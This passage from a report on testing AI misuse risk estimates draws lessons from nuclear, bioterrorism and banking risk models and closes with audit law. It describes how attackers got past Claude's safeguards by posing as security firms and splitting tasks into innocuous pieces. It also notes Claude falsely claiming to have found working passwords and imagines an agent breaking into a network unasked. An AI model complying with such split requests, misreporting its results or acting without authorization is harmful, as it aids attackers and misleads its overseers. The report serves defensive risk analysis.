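### Predicted and observed core melts

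Whether Three Mile Island refuted the one-in-20,000 estimate depends on which reactors and years one counts. If the estimate were right for every reactor, the table gives the chance of at least as many core melts as have occurred. The later reactor-year totals are approximate.

| Record | Reactor-years | Core melts | Chance if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US reactors, to Three Mile Island | 300 | 1 | 1.5% |
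| US commercial reactors, to date | 4,500 | 1 | 20% |
| World, counting accidents | 20,000 | 3 | 8% |
| World, counting reactors | 20,000 | 5 | 0.4% |

The first row is biased against the study because it counts reactor-years only up to the accident. The second is consistent with the study's estimate, but also with very different ones, since one core melt in 4,500 reactor-years gives a 95 percent range from about one in 180,000 to one in 800 per reactor-year.

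The last two rows add Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami flooded the plant. The same tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they weren't independent. If they had been, the record would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low. Counting them as one accident weakens that evidence, but it also means accepting the critics' point about common causes.

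Defenders of the estimates argue against pooling data from these reactors. Chernobyl's design was unlike any American one, and the Reactor Safety Study covered only two American plants. Operators also changed equipment and training after each accident, so rates based on old accidents overstate the present risk. Budnitz, who sat on the review panel in 1978, said in a 2015 lecture that the study's frequencies had turned out "more or less right" and that it had missed no important accident sequences.

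Critics reply that each accident looks like a special case afterwards. Fukushima's owner, for example, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, far above the plant's defences, but had not acted on this. An analyst who excludes every accident with an unusual cause will always find that the remaining reactors performed as predicted. Critics could also count several partial melts in early and experimental reactors, which would raise the observed rate.

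The critics seem right about the industry as a whole. The defenders may be right about the plants Rasmussen studied, but the records aren't enough to tell. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of Lewis's colleagues, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by operating experience.

The NRC tried again with NUREG-1150, a study of five plants finished in 1990. The central estimates for accidents that start inside the plant ranged from about 4 in a million per year at the safest plant to about 60 in a million at the least safe. The analysts asked panels of experts about the most disputed quantities and published the spread of the answers. The NRC also ordered a peer review of the 1989 draft before relying on it, because the results were to play a significant role in its policy on severe accidents.

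### Counting near misses

Lewis and colleagues had complained that people argued about whether Browns Ferry was a near miss instead of using the fire to improve the estimates. In 1979 the NRC began a programme that uses every serious event at an American reactor in this way. Analysts take the plant's event tree, mark which parts failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed. An event counts as a precursor if this chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000. UCS's *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency pump found to have been broken for some time.

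Suppose a regulator records 20 events in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 percent chance of leading to a core melt. The expected number of melts is 0.2, or one per 5,000 reactor-years, even if none occurred. The absence of melts in those 1,000 reactor-years would, by itself, only rule out rates above one per 333 reactor-years.

The programme's first report, on events from 1969 to 1979, implied a core-damage rate between about one in 600 and one in 200 per reactor-year, at least thirty times Rasmussen's figure. Three events, including Three Mile Island and the Browns Ferry fire, accounted for most of the estimated rate. The industry argued that the analysts had given too little credit to the defences that still worked and that the estimate was more than ten times too high.

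That dispute shows a limit of the method. The first part of each sequence happened, but the chance that the rest would have followed still comes from an event tree. If the tree leaves out a common cause, the precursor figure will leave it out too.

Near misses can also stay hidden. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's analysts later rated this a significant precursor to an accident. Neither the risk models nor years of inspections had revealed the hole, and the workers found it only because they were repairing a cracked nozzle nearby.

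In the nuclear case, outside review exposed the overconfidence, the trees revealed the faulty valves, and precursor analysis now detects many equipment problems. None of these checks found the hole at Davis-Besse, and no one acted in time on those that warned of small leaks.

AI misuse lacks much of what made these checks possible. A reactor has a fixed design and a finite list of parts, and its owner must report failures. Attackers hide their failures and look for the weakest safeguard. The risk from AI misuse comes entirely from deliberate attacks. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of their total because they couldn't estimate its probability with any confidence, and Lewis and colleagues agreed with the omission.

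### Several teams, one plant

An analyst can also test a method without waiting for accidents by having several teams apply it to the same plant. In the European ASSURANCE project, which ended in 2001, seven teams separately assessed one ammonia storage facility. Their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by several orders of magnitude. Teams that ranked the hazards by probability could also reach completely different conclusions from teams that ranked them by the severity of the worst outcome.

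Some of the spread came from choices that a reader of only one report would never notice, such as which database of pipe failures to use. If one team estimates that a pipe will burst once in 1,000 years and another estimates once in a million years, whether a regulator demands expensive changes or does nothing would depend on which report it commissioned. An earlier European exercise on human error in nuclear plants found wide differences even between teams that used the same method.

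Agreement is harder to interpret. Bartel notes that after the Reactor Safety Study, German analysts assessed the Biblis plant with similar techniques and got similar results. They could have repeated that study's mistakes. For AI, Jackson and colleagues propose building several risk models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do, so that differences in the results would show which assumptions matter most. They add that two models may give very different totals and still rank two safeguards in the same order. That would be useful, but the ammonia teams' results show that agreement on rankings can't be taken for granted either.

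Comparing seven teams' assessments of the same ammonia plant exposed a serious weakness without waiting for an accident, so this method should transfer to AI misuse better than the reactor record does. It cannot show which team was right. It would also be harder to use for AI misuse, because the seven teams could all visit the same plant, while teams modelling AI misuse would first have to agree on who the attackers are.

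### Estimating the risk of bioterrorism

In 2004 a presidential directive ordered regular assessments of biological threats, and in 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment, which covered 28 pathogens and toxins. Analysts used an event tree, much like Rasmussen's, that ran from a terrorist group's choice of agent through production, release and medical response to the number of casualties. Specialists estimated the probabilities, including those of the terrorists' decisions. Officials wanted the results mainly to decide which agents to prepare for.

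At the department's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment. Its 2008 report recommended that the department not use the assessment for decisions until it had corrected the faults. The committee thought the mathematics was needlessly complicated and objected that the department had published only relative risks, which hid how large any of them was. Its main objection was to the probabilities assigned to the terrorists' choices.

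Terrorists can change their plans when defences change, whereas a valve that fails once in 1,000 uses will keep failing at that rate whatever engineers do to the pump next to it. Suppose terrorists might use agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, or agent B, which would kill 800, and specialists think there is an 80 percent chance that an attack would use A. The government then stockpiles a drug that would cut deaths from A to 100.

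| Assumption about the attackers | Expected deaths per attack, no stockpile | With stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| They choose A 80% of the time, whatever the defences | 960 | 240 |
| They choose whichever agent kills more | 1,000 | 800 |

With fixed probabilities, the stockpile appears to prevent three-quarters of the deaths, but it prevents only a fifth if the attackers adapt. The committee wanted the department to treat terrorists' decisions as choices made in pursuit of a goal, and to calculate how they would respond to each defence.

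Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, who included staff of the department, replied in a 2010 article that no single method was good enough and that event trees were still useful. A probability for a terrorist's choice can express the analyst's uncertainty about what he will decide, rather than randomness in the choice itself. Specialists can also take adaptation into account when estimating that probability. In the example, they could estimate the probabilities again, assuming that the stockpile exists. If they then gave agent A a 10 percent chance, the same event tree would yield 730 deaths, close to the result for a fully adaptive attacker.

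Treating attackers as calculating opponents is also difficult, because the analyst has to know what they want and what they know. A group that had only ever learned to make agent A might use it despite the stockpile. The department's reply therefore seems correct in principle, as long as someone asks the specialists again about each possible defence. With 28 agents and many defences, that would take an enormous number of questions, and calculating the attackers' best response might be the only practical substitute.

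The department kept using event trees, producing further bioterrorism assessments in 2008 and 2010 and extending the approach to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department give officials more specific guidance on how to use the results.

Peer reviewers identified the problem with fixed probabilities within two years, before any attack had tested the assessment. No one could check the numbers themselves for errors, because there was nothing to compare them with. The best-known recent attack was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the US and which the FBI attributed to a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory.

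This case is closer to AI misuse than the others, since the attackers are people who can react. If one developer tightens its safeguards, some of them will move to another developer's model, and an estimate that holds their choices fixed will overstate how much the safeguards reduce harm. But the department mostly needed a ranking of agents, whereas an AI developer that compares residual harm with a limit needs an absolute number. Developers also have evidence that the department lacked, because some would-be attackers type their requests into the system that the developer is assessing.

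### Banks that modelled their own disasters

Regulators decide how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, written by a committee of central banks and supervisors in 2004, a bank could use its own model, with its supervisor's approval, to calculate the capital it needed for operational losses. These are losses from fraud, failed systems, lawsuits and similar events. In 2008, for example, a rogue trader cost Société Générale about 4.9 billion euros.

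The model had to estimate the annual loss that the bank would exceed in only one year out of 1,000. Banks combined their own loss records, usually covering at least five years, with data on losses at other banks and imagined scenarios. They typically estimated how many losses occur in a year and how large they are, then extrapolated to rare, very large losses.

An invented bank shows how unstable this was. It has ten losses a year above 1 million euros, and the chance that a loss exceeds $x$ million is $x^{-\alpha}$. The one-in-1,000-year loss is then roughly the largest of 10,000 losses, or

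$$L\approx 10{,}000^{1/\alpha}\ \text{million euros}$$

If the bank estimates $\alpha$ at 1.25 from its 50 recorded losses, $L$ is about 1.6 billion euros. But 50 losses determine $\alpha$ only to within about 0.18 either way. $L$ is 5.5 billion euros if $\alpha$ is 1.07, and 0.6 billion if $\alpha$ is 1.43. Two competent teams using the same records could produce estimates of $L$ that differ almost ninefold, and the bank would profit from accepting the lower one.

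Supervisors could not check such a figure against outcomes. If 20 banks used perfectly accurate models for ten years, there would be an 82 percent chance that none exceeded its figure. If the figures were so low that banks exceeded them five times as often as they should, the chance would still be 37 percent. Ten years without a breach would therefore be only 2.2 times as likely with accurate models as with these inaccurate ones.

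In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to end banks' option of using their own models to set capital for operational risk. It said that the models were too complex and that banks' practices varied so widely that nobody could compare the results, which had damaged confidence in banks' reported capital. The committee did not need to show that any particular model was wrong. Its final reforms, in 2017, replaced all the approaches to operational risk with a single formula, due to take effect in 2022 but later postponed to 2023 because of the pandemic.

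The formula multiplies an amount based on the size of the bank's business, $B$, by a factor that depends on its past losses:

$$\text{Capital}=B\times\ln\!\left(e-1+\left(\frac{15\,\bar{l}}{B}\right)^{0.8}\right)$$

Here $\bar{l}$ is the bank's average yearly loss over the previous ten years. The factor is 1 if $15\,\bar{l}$ equals $B$, and 1.24 if $15\,\bar{l}$ is twice $B$. A bank with no recorded losses must still hold 54 percent of $B$. National regulators may ignore past losses and set the factor to 1 for every bank.

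The formula is cruder than the models and may require an unusually well-run bank to hold more capital than it needs. The committee accepted this so that outsiders could recalculate the figures. Comparing banks with one another exposed the problem, which banks had missed in their internal validation and supervisors had missed when they approved the models.

AI regulators could not simply copy the Basel formula. It works because banks record thousands of small financial losses every year, and those losses are some evidence of how well a bank is run. An AI developer has no comparable losses to enter, and the number of users or the amount of computing power used to train a model may be a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Capital also covers a bank's losses after they happen, so the bank's figure can be useful even if the risk model behind it is wrong about the causes, whereas no reserve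 can make up for the deaths in an epidemic.

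## What observations would show an estimate to be wrong?

People need to find out that an estimate is too low before an epidemic happens. One year without an attack won't show this, because such a year is almost certain at any of the low rates in dispute. A single attack can refute a low estimate only if a rival estimate makes the attack much more likely. If a developer put the yearly chance of a successful attack at one in a million and its critics put it at one in 100, one such attack would favour the critics by 10,000 to one. In the invented bioterrorism example, the rival figures differed only fourfold, so one attack would be only weak evidence for the higher one.

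The parts of a risk model are much easier to test than the total. In the example, five people attempt an attack each year but one succeeds only every 200 years, so evidence about attempts accumulates a thousand times faster. Suppose there are really ten attempts a year, which would double the residual harm. A regulator who counted only successful attacks would be trying to distinguish a yearly chance of 0.5 percent from one of 1 percent, and would need about 600 years without a successful attack to reach a likelihood ratio of 20. If police and developers detected 60 percent of attempts, she would expect three detections a year if there were five attempts and six if there were ten. About three years of counting detections would typically be enough to reach the same ratio.

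Jackson and colleagues call this kind of checking partial model validation. Like precursor analysis at nuclear plants, it uses lesser events that happen often enough to count. An error in one part doesn't always make the total wrong, because errors can cancel out. There may be twice as many attempts as the analyst thought, for example, but each may be half as likely to succeed. Even if every part passes, the total can be wrong because the model leaves out a route of attack. One documented attack by an unlisted route is enough to refute a claim that the list was complete. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, so an outsider may have nothing to compare the attack with.

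### Counting detected attempts

If attempts average five a year and monitors detect 60 percent of them, the model predicts an average of three detections. The actual number will vary. If attempts are independent, the chance of exactly $k$ detections in a year is

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

where $\lambda$ is the expected number. With $\lambda=3$, the chance of no detections is 5 percent and the chance of ten or more is 0.1 percent. Either result would be a reason to doubt the estimate, but only if the analyst really knows the detection rate.

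| Share of attempts that monitors detect | Expected detections | Chance of none | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 61% | practically zero |
| 60% | 3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 5 | 0.7% | 3% |
| Unknown, anywhere from 10% to 90% | 0.5 to 4.5 | 15% | 0.3% |

An unknown detection rate greatly weakens the evidence from a year with few detections, since poor monitoring could explain it. It weakens the evidence from a year with many detections much less, because monitors can't detect more attempts than there are. Even if they caught every attempt, ten detections would be surprising if attempts averaged five a year. False alarms, however, can inflate the count. If seven of the ten turned out to be students asking questions that looked suspicious, the count would be three, as predicted.

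Three detections are also consistent with more than one estimate. There could be five attempts a year with 60 percent detected, or 30 attempts with 10 percent detected. Residual harm would be 500 deaths in the first case and 3,000 in the second. Righetti ran into this problem with ricin, for which public records and specialists' estimates differed widely.

A developer can measure the detection rate by paying testers to behave like attackers and counting how many its monitors catch. If the monitors caught 30 of 50, the rate would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 46 to 72 percent, and the chance of a year with no detections would be between 3 and 10 percent. Real attackers have more reason to hide than testers, so the true rate is probably lower.

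Comparing the findings of two independent sets of monitors is another check. Suppose a developer finds six people attempting an attack, the police separately find five, and three people are on both lists. The police found half of the developer's six, which suggests that they find about half of all such people, so there were about ten in total. But careless attackers are more likely to be on both lists, which would make this total too low.

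### Testing the other parts

Each remaining part of the model also makes testable predictions. The table's likelihood ratios compare the model's figure with one three times higher or three times lower. The first three rows use the bioterrorism example, in which one attacker in seven gets unrestricted help despite the safeguards. The last row uses an invented model of ransomware, because nobody can safely test how many people an epidemic would kill.

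| Part | The model's figure | Result that should raise it | Likelihood ratio | Result that should lower it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5 a year, 60% detected | 10 detections in a year | 150 | No detections in a year | 7 |
| Access through safeguards | 1 attacker in 7 gets through | 10 of 20 testers get through | 1,000 | None of 20 gets through | 8 |
| One step of the attack | 1 in 10 of those who reach it complete it | 10 of 30 volunteers complete it | 390 | None of 30 completes it | 9 |
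| Damage | 1 successful attack in 100 costs over $10 million | 3 of 20 attacks cost that much | 19 | None of 300 costs that much | 7 |

In all four rows, a high count is stronger evidence for raising the estimate than a zero is for lowering it, because a high count is far less likely under the model. This should suit a regulator who worries mainly about underestimates.

Tripling one part of the estimate can change the total more than tripling another. Residual harm would rise from 500 deaths a year to 1,500 if there were three times as many attempts, or if a step were three times easier. It would rise only to 1,000 if three attackers in seven got past the safeguards instead of one, because some attackers would have succeeded without AI. For the same reason, even perfect safeguards could not reduce harm below the baseline of 250 deaths a year.

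How much the access test should change the estimate depends on who the testers are. If they are more skilled than the attackers and still fail, the estimate should fall further than the table indicates. But novices failing in an afternoon is weak evidence about whether someone who persists for six months would fail.

To test the probabilities assigned to the steps of an attack, the most useful volunteers for each step are those who have already completed the previous one. Their success rate is the conditional probability that the estimate should use. A high rate would reveal a link between steps, which can make the product of their separate probabilities far too low. The 2025 laboratory trial had too few successes at its core tasks for this test. Researchers could instead give new volunteers the finished result of one step and have them begin at the next, but that would measure the success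 rate of typical novices and miss the link.

Damage is the hardest part to check, even for ransomware. Three very expensive attacks among 20 would be strong evidence that the model understates the largest losses, but an analyst would need to see hundreds of attacks without a very expensive one to justify lowering the estimate. For an epidemic, the best available evidence is indirect, such as how fast natural outbreaks spread and how quickly vaccines arrive.

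### What the misuse cases of 2025 and 2026 can test

Developers have begun to publish cases of real misuse. The best known is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 the company detected a group using its Claude model to break into computer networks, and it believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The operators got past the model's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

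If "a handful" means five, the success rate was about one target in six, with a 95 percent range of roughly 6 to 35 percent. This is a rare measurement of how often a real attacker using AI succeeds. It comes from one skilled group that chose its own targets, so it would be a poor guide to amateurs. Anthropic also may not know about every successful intrusion.

The campaign is also relevant to SaferAI's estimate that the AI systems of 2025 would lower losses from espionage by top state teams, partly by hindering skilled attackers. Claude sometimes hindered this group, for example by claiming to have found passwords that did not work. But the group was well resourced and still gave Claude most of the work, which is some evidence that Claude helped, though one campaign cannot show that average losses rose.

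No published estimate appears to have predicted how often such campaigns would occur. Anthropic had found that its models' cyber capabilities were doubling every six months and predicted that they would continue to evolve, but it did not predict a number of attacks. SaferAI's models include figures for attackers and attempts, which could be combined with a detection rate to forecast detections. However, the models cover AI systems as of October 2025, and the campaign had already happened by then.

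In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the actor, the model's contribution and the potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

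The figure of 832 is not an estimate of attempts, because Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, one attacker can have several accounts, and nobody knows how many accounts escaped notice. The change in the mix of low-risk and riskier accounts is more informative, although they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. If the true mix hadn't changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. That is possible, but it seems more likely that attackers' behaviour changed as well. The scores measure how concerning an account was, not how likely its attack was to succeed, so a risk modeller can't use them as probabilities.

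Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it, and criminals who stole data from companies and demanded payment. The company chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. A longer list next year could therefore mean more misuse, more staff looking for it or a looser definition of "notable".

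The same publication describes people using Claude to write software for conventional weapons, which Anthropic calls a new category of misuse since its November 2025 report. A cell in Yemen used it to develop guidance software for a rocket and test-fired one, apparently without success. This shows that a model of total misuse harm limited to biological and cyber attacks would be incomplete, though it does not show that any published probability was wrong. The case is also relevant to access, because the safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests, and its members divided their work across sessions to hide its purpose.

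The number of biological attempts depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five cases in which users got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic withheld the researchers' names and countries partly because it was unsure of their aims. Five cases in eight months would be well above the three a year in the invented example. But that example counts novices trying to start an epidemic, and these were scientists whose research might have had a peaceful purpose, so none of the five clearly belongs in the count. An analyst could therefore include anywhere from none to all five, depending on the figure they wanted.

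Anthropic found no misuse cases involving Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable model families, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. The detection rate is unknown. Stronger safeguards may have defeated or deterred attackers, few attackers may have tried these models, or some may have escaped notice. Outsiders can't tell which, and The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that nobody can verify what Anthropic says about misuse.

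Analysts also need to separate misuse from incidents in which an AI agent acts without authorization. The espionage campaign was misuse, even though Claude did most of the work, because people chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in. If an agent broke into a company's network during a test without being asked, there would be no attacker, so counting the incident as a detection would make misuse attempts look more common than they are. The incident could still be evidence of how well the system can complete the steps of an attack. The harm from such incidents belongs in a separate model, which would replace the number of attackers with the number of agents running and the chance that their controls fail.

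### From a thousand test requests to a million users' requests

Safeguard tests use far fewer requests than a model receives in deployment. A model might refuse all 1,000 harmful requests in a test and still comply with a few in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of such rare failures with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to predict floods larger than any on record.

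A single refusal carries little information, so they measure the probability that each request produces a harmful answer. They sometimes calculate this from the model's own word probabilities and sometimes ask the same question hundreds of times. A request that the model nearly always refuses might still succeed one time in 10,000. They then take the ten riskiest test requests, fit a line to them on a special scale, and extend the line to rarer and riskier requests. If $p_n$ is the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds, the line corresponds to

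$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

where the test results determine $C$ and $\beta$. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest one in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then $-\ln p_n$ shrinks by a factor of 1.5 whenever $n$ grows tenfold.

| Number of requests | Riskiest request's chance of a harmful answer | Source |
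|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the developer tried each test request once, it would probably see no harmful answer, but someone who found the riskiest of a million requests could expect one after about 15 tries. Even if each of the million requests had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, trying them all once would give a 63 percent chance of at least one.

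Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 requests from only 900, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecast for the riskiest request was too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on a bell curve. A factor of ten is a large error, since the true risk behind a forecast of one in 15 could be as low as one in 150 or as high as two in three.

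They tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, and argue that going further requires only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because extending a test of 1,000 requests to a billion means going a millionfold beyond the data, where a slight bend in the line would cause a much larger error.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined when the method fails. The method assumes that the riskiest requests continue to follow the line, and that the test set includes the kinds of request that will be riskiest after release. When they tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

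A rare kind of request can make an estimate wrong even if the developer draws the test requests at random. In one experiment, optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of requests. A test set of 44 requests would contain none of them about 87 percent of the time, while a deployment of 891 would contain at least one about 94 percent of the time. A line fitted to a test set without these attacks describes only the ordinary requests. Two sets of requests can also look almost the same overall but differ by any amount in their riskiest requests.

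Their remedy is to train the AI model until its risks become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of requests into a small pretend test and a large pretend deployment, forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error on new requests by factors of 14 to 60. However, a model can become more predictable by becoming riskier. When they trained a model without guarding against this, its forecasts improved, but its highest chance of revealing a secret password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. To prevent this, their main method blocks changes that would raise a request's risk.

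The method is promising but unproven for the models that matter most, because Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on artificial tasks. On the real toxic prompts, a version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the typical error by a little less than half (the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2). They also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

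Neither paper deals fully with attackers who adapt. An attacker searches for the rare kind of request that works instead of drawing requests at random, and may share it, after which it is no longer rare. A forecast based on last month's requests would then be far too low. A successful attack might also need hundreds of harmful answers, not just one. The extrapolation helps to estimate access through safeguards, but it can't replace the rest of the model.

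The developer can check this forecast within days of a release. In the example, the riskiest of the first 10,000 requests should have about a one-in-460 chance of producing a harmful answer. If one turned out to have a one-in-15 chance, which had only a 1 percent probability under the forecast, the developer would have reason to tighten the safeguards before the millionth request.

### When a warning changes what happens

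A warning can make the forecast it contains look wrong. Suppose the developer in the example publishes its estimate of five attempts a year, the government responds by checking the identity of everyone who buys laboratory supplies, and attempts fall to one. Someone might then conclude that the estimate had been too high. Publicity could also increase attempts by giving people the idea of trying.

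An analyst can reduce this problem by forecasting what will happen under each policy, then scoring only the forecast for the policy that took effect. Each policy has to be specific, unlike the "practical" efforts that Saeri's panel imagined. For example, the analyst could predict three detections if the safeguards stay as they are and one if the developer starts checking identities.

Predicting events that come before the intervention also helps. When Anthropic bans an account, it may prevent a successful attack, but the attempt has already happened and can still be counted. Laboratory results with volunteers don't depend on warnings to attackers, and a developer can keep testing an old version of its safeguards. Some effects will remain hard to measure. For example, if attackers move to another company's model, the first developer's count will fall, although total harm may not.

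### When no attacks without AI remain

If attackers come to use AI as routinely as Jackson and colleagues expect, real-world attacks will provide no baseline for measuring uplift. In the example, a developer could claim that the baseline had risen from 250 deaths a year to 450, so its model added only 50 of the 500 deaths. Attack records could not disprove this claim.

This matters much less for the total, which a regulator can still check from attempts and success rates among people who do use AI.

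To check an estimate of added harm, the developer could record the baseline now, with its evidence, and agree not to change it without new evidence. The baseline would become less accurate as laboratory equipment and defences changed. Internet-only groups in uplift trials would provide new evidence if researchers can prevent participants from using AI. The developer could also compare the new model with older ones whose weights anyone can download. Those models will remain available for testing, and they are closer than internet access alone to what an attacker would use if the developer withheld its new model.

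### Fixing the predictions in advance

An estimate can be so vague that no observation would contradict it. Anthropic's prediction that cyber capabilities would continue to evolve, for example, would have been consistent with one campaign or fifty. Even a numerical estimate can be impossible to refute if its authors are free to explain away each surprise. They could blame poor monitoring for a year with no detections or, if there were ten, say that seven did not really count.

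The remedy is to write down the predictions, and how each result will change the estimate, before the results arrive. Suppose an analyst's best guess is five attempts a year and she is 90 percent sure that the true average is between one and 12. If she represents this belief with a gamma distribution, a standard choice for rates, and monitors detect 60 percent of attempts, then after $n$ years with a total of $k$ detections her new estimate is

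$$\frac{2+k}{0.4+0.6n}\ \text{attempts a year}$$

After one year this is $k+2$. In the example, each attempt adds 100 expected deaths a year, so anyone can calculate the new residual harm from the count.

She might try to protect her estimate by making it vaguer. Suppose she keeps the average of five but says only that the true number is probably between almost zero and 26. A year with no detections would then be unsurprising, with a probability of 57 percent instead of 16. But the rule would also make her revise her estimate more, because she was less certain beforehand.

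| Detections in the first year | New residual harm, range of 1 to 12 | New residual harm, range of almost 0 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 deaths a year | 30 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

If she were instead certain that the number was exactly five, her estimate would never change, but ten detections in a year would have a probability of 0.1 percent under that estimate, and a regulator could reject it. With a fixed rule, she must either revise her estimate or risk it being shown to be wrong.

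The rule works only if she also specifies what counts as an attempt, which monitoring system does the counting, how she measured its detection rate and who decides unclear cases such as Anthropic's five biological ones. Otherwise people will dispute the count instead of the estimate. If the developer replaces its monitors mid-year, it can run the old and new systems on the same requests for a month to make the two counts comparable.

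Some events should prompt a revision before the year is over. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe preferred updating estimates after important events to updating them only on fixed dates. Their examples were the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign, a capability test result and the failure of a core assumption. They also suggested recording the assumption behind each number, the evidence for it and the level of confidence, so that the people who maintain the risk model can see which assumptions new information undermines.

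These triggers need numbers too, because a developer could otherwise decide that a new AI model was not "much" more capable. In the example, the developer could promise to recalculate within two weeks if more than five of 20 testers got past the safeguards. That result would have about a 5 percent chance if the one-in-seven figure were right. Jackson and colleagues note that thresholds fixed in advance probably require simpler risk models that are easier to repeat. A simple risk model leaves out more, but a developer would also find it harder to hide an adjustment.

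## How could a regulator audit an estimate?

Rules for revising an estimate are useful only if outsiders can check that the developer followed them. The European Union and three American states now regulate how the largest AI developers assess catastrophic risk, and the EU and Illinois provide for outside checks. As of October 2026, none of these jurisdictions requires developers to state residual harm as a number.

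### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which includes large-scale biological and cyber attacks. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025. Signatories must ensure that the systemic risks from their models "are acceptable", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, but the Code does not define an acceptable level of risk.

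Measure 3.3 of the Code requires risk modelling, and signatories must also estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, either in words such as "moderate" or in numbers. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that there is no consensus on what they are. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a company may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. This might be possible for a model too weak to help anyone, but no test of a capable model is likely to meet that standard.

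Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives this date and says companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. These powers would be enough to audit an estimate, provided the company's estimate is more than a one-word rating. The Code also requires companies to have independent evaluators test their models, unless a company shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or can't find a qualified evaluator.

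California's SB 53 sets a minimum severity for a catastrophe but no minimum probability. The archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The invented bioterrorism example had a 0.5 percent chance each year of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, and a court would have to decide whether that risk is "material".

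The definition also affects what an estimate should count. It excludes information available in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model (a broad, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't exclude information by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers. The definition covers only cyber attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 would probably not count, because people approved its main steps. A developer could comply with SB 53 without estimating most of the harm that SaferAI's cyber models cover.

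The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, summaries of their assessments. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years, so a later investigator could compare it with the summary. Anterola and colleagues describe the law as penalising a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban may unintentionally discourage numerical estimates, because it is much easier to show that "500 deaths a year" is false than that "low" is, and a cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to publish "low".

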